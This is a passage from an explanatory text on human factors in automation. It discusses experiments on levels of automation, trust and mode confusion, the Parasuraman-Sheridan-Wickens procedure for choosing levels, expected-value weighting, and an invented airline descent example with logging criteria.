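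In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), novice students worked through a simulated emergency at two levels of automation. At the lower level, the system acted when the operator told it to. At the higher level, it worked largely by itself unless the operator intervened, though the operator still had to approve critical decisions.

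| Measure | Lower level | Higher level | What the difference suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response time on a second task | 12.49 seconds | 10.06 seconds | Less workload at the higher level |
| Time pressure, from the NASA-TLX | 19.1 | 28.1 | More workload at the higher level |
| Overall NASA-TLX score | 22.2 | 25.4 | No significant difference |

Heart rate variability and brief workload ratings during the task also pointed to more workload at the higher level. Perhaps students felt hurried when the system would carry on without them. As in partially automated cars, the measures disagreed, so an evaluator can't assume that a higher level of automation reduces effort.

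Trust in the procedure system partly depended on the person. Students who scored higher on a separate trust questionnaire also tended to trust the system more, with correlations of 0.374 at the lower level of automation and 0.429 at the higher. If an evaluator tests different people at each level, a difference in trust may therefore come from the people rather than the automation. Schreck and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same people at both levels.

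People may also prefer a level of automation other than the one that gives the best results. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people did a task with a robot at four levels of automation and made fewer errors at each higher level. But they were most absorbed in the task and felt most in control of the action at the two middle levels. An operator who feels little control at the highest level might choose not to use it, although the experiment did not test that choice.

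Adaptive automation, which shifts work between the person and the machine as conditions change, may avoid the trade-off. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Performance improved by about 0.35 standard units, workload fell by about 0.50, and trust rose by about 0.40, though the trust results varied widely.

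These figures do not show what happens when a designer raises the degree of automation, because the comparison mixes fixed automation with no automation. The analysis also treats higher trust as an improvement, whether or not that trust is warranted. Johnson warns that badly designed adaptation can cause mode confusion.

Neither Griffiths and colleagues nor Schreck and colleagues measured mode awareness. The closest evidence comes from Feldhütter and colleagues, who found that drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between two SAE levels than when they used only one. That experiment shows the effect of adding a level, not of replacing a lower level with a higher one. A car that offers only Level 3 might cause fewer mode errors than a car that offers Level 3 and a lower level, even though the first car has the higher degree of automation.

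An experimenter could test whether confusion comes from the degree of automation or from the number of modes by giving some drivers only a low level of automation, some only a high level, and some both. Each group would need to experience both real failures and mode changes that the car makes by design, with a freeze-and-ask test soon after each one. The experiment could also show whether drivers in each group trust the car too much.

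## Choosing a level of automation

An evaluator who has measured the workload saving, the mode confusion and the misplaced trust still has to decide how much of the work to automate. In the experiments on degree of automation, no level was best for every task, so the evaluator can't choose one from these results alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offer a procedure for choosing.

### The 2000 procedure

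The procedure treats each type of function separately. For a system that helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, it might go like this:

1. Sort the work into the four types. The system collects aircraft positions, predicts which aircraft will come too close, chooses a turn or a climb, and sends the instruction.
2. Pick a trial level of automation for each type.
3. Test how those levels affect the controllers' workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Mode confusion and trust belong here too.
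4. Change any level that causes trouble, and test again.
5. Test the levels that remain against the reliability of the automation and the cost of a wrong decision or action.
6. If this leads to another change, go back to step 3, because the change may affect the controllers.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the criteria in step 3 primary and those in step 5 secondary. *Designing automation for human use* adds ease of integration with other systems to the secondary criteria. Secondary criteria are tested later, but reliability is still required. A system that controllers find easy to use should still fail at step 5 if it often sends aircraft towards each other.

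The tests will often leave a range of acceptable levels. Suppose that, compared with working without help, controllers choose better manoeuvres at level 4, where the system suggests one, but do worse above level 6, where it acts without giving them time to veto. Level 4 is then the lower bound for decisions and level 6 the upper bound, and the secondary criteria determine the choice between 4, 5 and 6. Going below the lower bound is not a cautious choice, because a system that lists every possible manoeuvre, as at level 2, might give a controller more to read without reducing how much she has to think.

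Both bounds apply only to the design that the evaluator tested. A clearer signal that the system is about to act might raise the upper bound, and a new display might lower it.

Designers have often used simple rules to decide what to automate. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes one rule that automates every function a machine can perform and leaves the rest to people. Another automates a function unless hiring a person would be cheaper. Neither rule considers the operator, who may end up unsure which functions they are responsible for.

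Inagaki also argues that designers should decide when each party does the work, as well as who does it. Pilots often let the automation control both the aircraft's course and its height during the cruise, then take one of them back for the descent. An evaluator should therefore go through the procedure for each phase of the work, and also cover what happens when a level of automation becomes unavailable. In one of Inagaki's examples, pilots have programmed an automatic landing when the wind changes and they have to use the opposite runway, which isn't equipped for automatic landings. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time.

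### How risk lowers the upper bound

In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel of the US National Research Council recommends that automation of tasks with greater uncertainty and risk go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4). The panel favours high levels of automation for collecting and presenting information, provided that the automation is reliable.

The panel also recommends that controllers carry out a suggestion by hand or by voice, because doing so encourages them to review it. Similarly, when a controller sends instructions to an aircraft as data, the panel recommends that the pilot choose to load them into the flight management system rather than have the computer do so automatically.

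Level 4 offers limited protection against too much trust, because a controller can accept a suggestion without thinking about it. A system that suggests a manoeuvre has also already selected an action, which puts it beyond the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed. The few available experiments found that performance after failures was worst beyond that boundary. An evaluator who goes no higher than level 4 still has to test what operators do when the suggestion is wrong.

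The panel does not rule out levels above 4, but it says that such a design must prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skills and teamwork. The design must also let people counteract complacency, recover from a failure, and resolve the conflict if aircraft come too close. The panel also suggests considering automation whose level users can adjust to their workload. This might keep controllers in practice, but it gives them more modes to keep track of.

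The 2000 paper adopts much the same limit, but this is not independent support, because Wickens and Parasuraman were also among the editors of the panel's report.

As one exception to the limit, the panel recommends high levels of automation for decisions that involve little uncertainty and risk. For example, a controller gains nothing from approving where the computer puts each aircraft's label on the radar screen, and frequent approval requests would add back the work that the automation was supposed to save.

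The other exception is for decisions so urgent that an operator could not respond in time. But urgency alone doesn't justify a high level. An airliner's collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent, and they should start within five seconds. Inagaki still places this system at level 4, because the pilots fly the manoeuvre and may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong, as it occasionally is. A higher level is easier to justify if even fast operators would miss the deadline, the automation is rarely wrong, and acting unnecessarily does little harm.

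Inagaki finds such a case in the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots pulled up as soon as the ground proximity warning sounded, but they did not retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have avoided the crash if it had retracted the speed brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust. He finds it hard to imagine a situation in which anyone would want full thrust and extended speed brakes at once.

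This is a persuasive argument for automating one narrow action, because the machine would only have to detect two contradictory settings, not calculate how to escape from the mountain. But the aircraft would be retracting the brakes without a command from the pilots, so it would have to make the change obvious. Otherwise, the pilots might later believe that the brakes were still out.

### Supplying the missing weights

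The procedure specifies what an evaluator should test but not how to combine the results. Suppose level 6 saves more effort than level 4 but also causes more mode confusion. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they give no weights for comparing such benefits and drawbacks, so two evaluators could follow every step with the same data and choose different levels. *Designing automation for human use* reviews several quantitative models and describes combining them with the qualitative approach as an important need for future research.

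*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers one way to supply weights, using expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The method needs the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, the gains from right decisions and the losses from wrong ones, and the probability of a failure.

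Let *p* be the share of cases with a failure. The operator misses a share *mₕ* of failures and raises false alarms in a share *fₕ* of safe cases, and *mₐ* and *fₐ* are the same rates for the automation. *M* is how much worse it is to miss a failure than to detect it, and *F* is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly staying silent. The automation has the higher expected value if

p × (mₕ − mₐ) × M > (1 − p) × (fₐ − fₕ) × F

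The left side is the gain from missing fewer failures, and the right side is the loss from raising more false alarms. The invented alarm described earlier missed 1 of 100 hazards in 100,000 cases and raised 1,998 false alarms. Suppose an operator without the alarm would miss 20 of the hazards and raise 100 false alarms. The alarm then prevents 19 misses but adds 1,898 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

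If the hazard were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. The answer therefore depends heavily on *p*, which is hard to estimate for very rare failures.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare modes of automation. To compare levels, the evaluator should measure the error rates of the operator and the machine working together. If an alarm detects 99% of hazards but the operator ignores half of its warnings, the combined miss rate will be higher than 1%.

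Using expected values still requires judgement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed failure. But the evaluator has to write that judgement down as a number, which other people can then dispute.

### A worked example with two levels

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An airline is considering a flight computer that plans a new descent when a controller assigns a different runway. At level 4, it suggests a descent and the pilots enter it themselves. At level 6, it displays the descent and flies it unless they cancel within a set time. They can also switch the function off and plan the descent on their own, which counts as zero benefit. The formula is

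net benefit = share of occasions used × (workload benefit − mode-confusion cost − failure cost)

The amounts in brackets are average points per 1,000 times the pilots use the function, where one point is worth an hour of hard work saved. A workload benefit of 6 points is thus about 22 seconds of effort saved per runway change, and 10 points is 36 seconds.

| Design | Share used | Workload benefit | Mode-confusion cost | Failure cost | Net benefit |
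| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Level 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Level 6, mode confusion halved | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Level 6, mode confusion halved and used more | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |

Level 6 saves the most effort, but in its original form it is a worse choice than Level 4. The two levels are equally good when pilots use them, since the bracketed term is 4 points for both, but pilots use Level 4 more often.

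A redesign that halves mode confusion would raise level 6 to 3.6 points, the same as level 4. Persuading pilots to use the original level 6 as often as level 4 would also raise it to 3.6 points (0.9 × 4). If the airline halves mode confusion and use rises to 80%, level 6 scores 4.8 points and becomes the better choice.

Low trust reduces the net benefit here because the bracket is positive. Suppose the airline discovers that the computer often plans descents that are too steep, and that the failure cost of the original level 6 is 11 points. The bracket becomes 10 − 4 − 11, or −5. At 60% use, the function does 3 points of harm, and at 80% it does 4. The pilots' reluctance to use the function now limits the harm, and a campaign to raise their trust would increase it. An evaluator should therefore find out whether the bracket is positive before recommending anything that increases use.

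### Testing the assumptions

The formula multiplies average use by average benefit, which is correct only if pilots use the function as much where it works badly as where it works well. Suppose the redesigned level 6 is worth 9 points per 1,000 occasions on ordinary approaches, which make up 80% of the total, and −6 points on unusual ones. The average is 6 points, as in the table. Pilots who use the function on 80% of both kinds of approach get the 4.8 points in the table. Pilots who use it on every ordinary approach and no unusual ones also use it on 80% of approaches, but they get 7.2 points. Better calibration can therefore add more than a general rise in trust.

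The formula also subtracts a fixed number of points for mode confusion per use, but intermittent use may increase mode confusion, as with the wary driver described earlier. If the airline measured 4 points of mode confusion in a simulator where everyone used the function every time, and irregular use raises that to 6 points, the net benefit of the original level 6 falls from 2.4 points to 1.2. The airline needs to measure mode confusion at the rate of use it expects.

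Some mode confusion occurs when the automation is off, as with the filmed Tesla drivers. The formula leaves out such errors because it counts costs only when the operator is using the automation. If these errors subtract 1 point per 1,000 occasions of non-use, the original level 6 loses another 0.4 points.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem. Suppose the redesigned level 6 has a failure cost of 2 points, all from one kind of accident that counts for a million points and happens once in 500 million uses. If the true rate is once in 100 million, the failure cost is 10 points and the bracket falls from 6 to −2. No ordinary trial could distinguish these rates. Pilots would have to use the function about 300 million times without an accident to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the rate is below one in 100 million.

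Evaluators have to estimate the risk from events that come before an accident, such as late corrections. The National Research Council's panel says the safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the time available exceeds the time people need to recover. It warns that a model based on median response times can have very different implications from one based on the longest times. For example, if pilots have 12 seconds to correct a bad descent and the median pilot takes 5, a model that uses only the median predicts no accidents. But if one pilot in 50 takes 15 seconds, one bad descent in 50 ends in an accident. Response times measured in simulators may also be too short, because participants know that something unusual could happen.

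The panel's concern with worst cases suggests choosing by a criterion other than expected value. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss such criteria. A well-known one in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This avoids estimating tiny probabilities, but the possibility of one terrible accident that will almost certainly never happen can rule out a system that would prevent many ordinary accidents.

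Even an accurate average can hide how benefits and risks are divided. The airline saves training time and the pilots save effort, but passengers and people on the ground also bear the risk of a crash. In a car, the driver gets an easier journey, while a cyclist may bear part of the risk. If a formula adds a gain of ten points for the driver to a loss of four for the cyclist, the result is a gain of six, though the cyclist never agreed to the exchange. The evaluator should list the benefits and risks for each group before adding them up, including those for the operators, who may be blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

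### Minimum requirements and weighted sums

Because net benefit is a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one respect can make up for any loss in another. Suppose the airline also considers a level 7 version, which flies the new descent at once and then informs the pilots. Its workload benefit is 20 points, its mode-confusion cost is 8 and its failure cost is 4, and pilots use it on 80% of occasions. Its net benefit is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 points, which is higher than that of the redesigned level 6, even though it causes four times as much mode confusion.

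A minimum safety requirement prevents this exchange. If the airline rejects any design with a mode-confusion cost above 3 points, level 7 and the original level 6 both fail, however much effort they save. The airline then compares the net benefits of the designs that pass and chooses the redesigned level 6. Similarly, the FAA's design standard allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement.

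*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a 2003 conference paper by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes how NASA engineers chose levels of automation for the functions of a future crewed spacecraft. They used a questionnaire for designers, programmers and operators, and its first version combined all the answers into one level. The team came to see this as a major flaw, because an efficient system is no use if its operators don't trust it.

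The revised questionnaire gives two limits for each function, one based on trust and one on costs and benefits, and the team designs to the lower one. If trust sets the lower limit, the team can try to raise it through test projects and training; if costs and benefits set it, they can look for a cheaper or more useful design. Proud and colleagues mention software that rated landing sites with a single number to be compared with 1. Users found the idea foreign and did not trust it, so under this method a higher level of automation would have gained nothing until they did.

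The results were plausible. Functions used during ascent, when there is little time, tended to get higher levels than those used in other phases, and decisions tended to get the lowest levels. But Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so a result of 5 did not reliably correspond to level 5 on their eight-level scale. The results could show only that one function should have a higher level than another.

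Some of the trust limit's questions are about matters close to mode confusion, such as how well a person can understand the function and how much they have to guess about what the computer will do next. Others are about how hard the software is to write. The limit may therefore rise because the function works better or because training has made people more comfortable with it, but only better performance justifies a higher level of automation. An evaluator should set the upper limit by how well the automation performs and use operators' trust to predict how much they will use it.

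Minimum requirements also have problems. A limit of 3 points is as much a judgement as any weight, and it rejects a design that scores 3.1 but accepts one that scores 2.9, though a test may be too small to distinguish them. A badly chosen requirement can also make a system less safe. Requiring the driver to approve every action, for example, would rule out automatic emergency braking. Requirements should therefore limit harmful outcomes where possible, and the evaluator should apply them to manual work as well. If pilots planning their own descents make more dangerous mistakes than the redesigned level 6 does, rejecting level 6 for missing the limit would leave passengers worse off.

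A requirement is most useful where a mistake could kill people or where those at risk gain nothing. A weighted sum is usually good enough for small delays and for differences in comfort or convenience.

### What to log after introduction

The choice of level rests on predictions that may be wrong, including the share of use, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the example. Jamieson and Skraaning write that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. Both are critics of such models, but their judgement is a good reason to keep measuring once real operators have the system.

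The evaluator should decide in advance which findings would reopen the choice, because people who have paid for a system and got used to it may be slow to admit that it isn't working. For the airline that chose the redesigned level 6, the plan might look like this:

| What to log | Finding that should reopen the choice |
| --- | --- |
| Share of use, by pilot and by type of approach | Use falls below 60%, where level 4 would do as well, or is as high on unusual approaches as on ordinary ones |
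| Every mode change, its cause, and what the pilots did next | Mode errors exceed the limit, or a dangerous one occurs that nobody had predicted |
| Plans that the pilots cancelled, and plans that they should have cancelled | Pilots often cancel good plans or let bad ones through |
| Failures, and the time pilots took to recover | The slowest recoveries come close to the time available |
| Workload in each phase of the flight | The saving has disappeared, or the peak has risen |
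| Changes to software, procedures, training and traffic | A change adds a mode, alters an existing one or leaves less time to recover |

The 60% in the table is level 4's net benefit (3.6 points per 1,000 uses) divided by that of the redesigned level 6 (6 points per 1,000 uses). The airline should recalculate it if the real costs differ from the predicted ones.

A log records that a pilot cancelled a plan but not why, so the airline should also interview some pilots soon afterwards. It should look at individuals and groups as well as the average. If half of the pilots use level 6 all the time and the rest use it 20% of the time, the average is 60%, but no pilot's use is close to that. The National Research Council's panel points to large national differences in how people rely on automation, so results from one country's pilots may not hold for another's.

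One dangerous mode error can be enough reason to reconsider the level of automation, even if average results are still good. The airline should first find out whether the same sequence could happen again and whether other crews could correct it in time. Meanwhile, it can go back to level 4, provided pilots have kept in practice with it.

Recovery needs regular testing, because a successful system gradually removes the conditions in which people learned to work without it. The panel concludes that controllers who rarely use their manual skills are likely to react more slowly in an emergency that requires them. It recommends designing systems so that recovery does not depend on skills that are likely to fade. It also warns that automation that increases capacity will increase traffic density. Suppose controllers need 40 seconds to take over after a failure and have 60 seconds when the system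 is new. If denser traffic cuts the time available to 45 seconds and lack of practice raises the time needed to 50, they can no longer recover in time, even though the automation is as reliable as when it was new.
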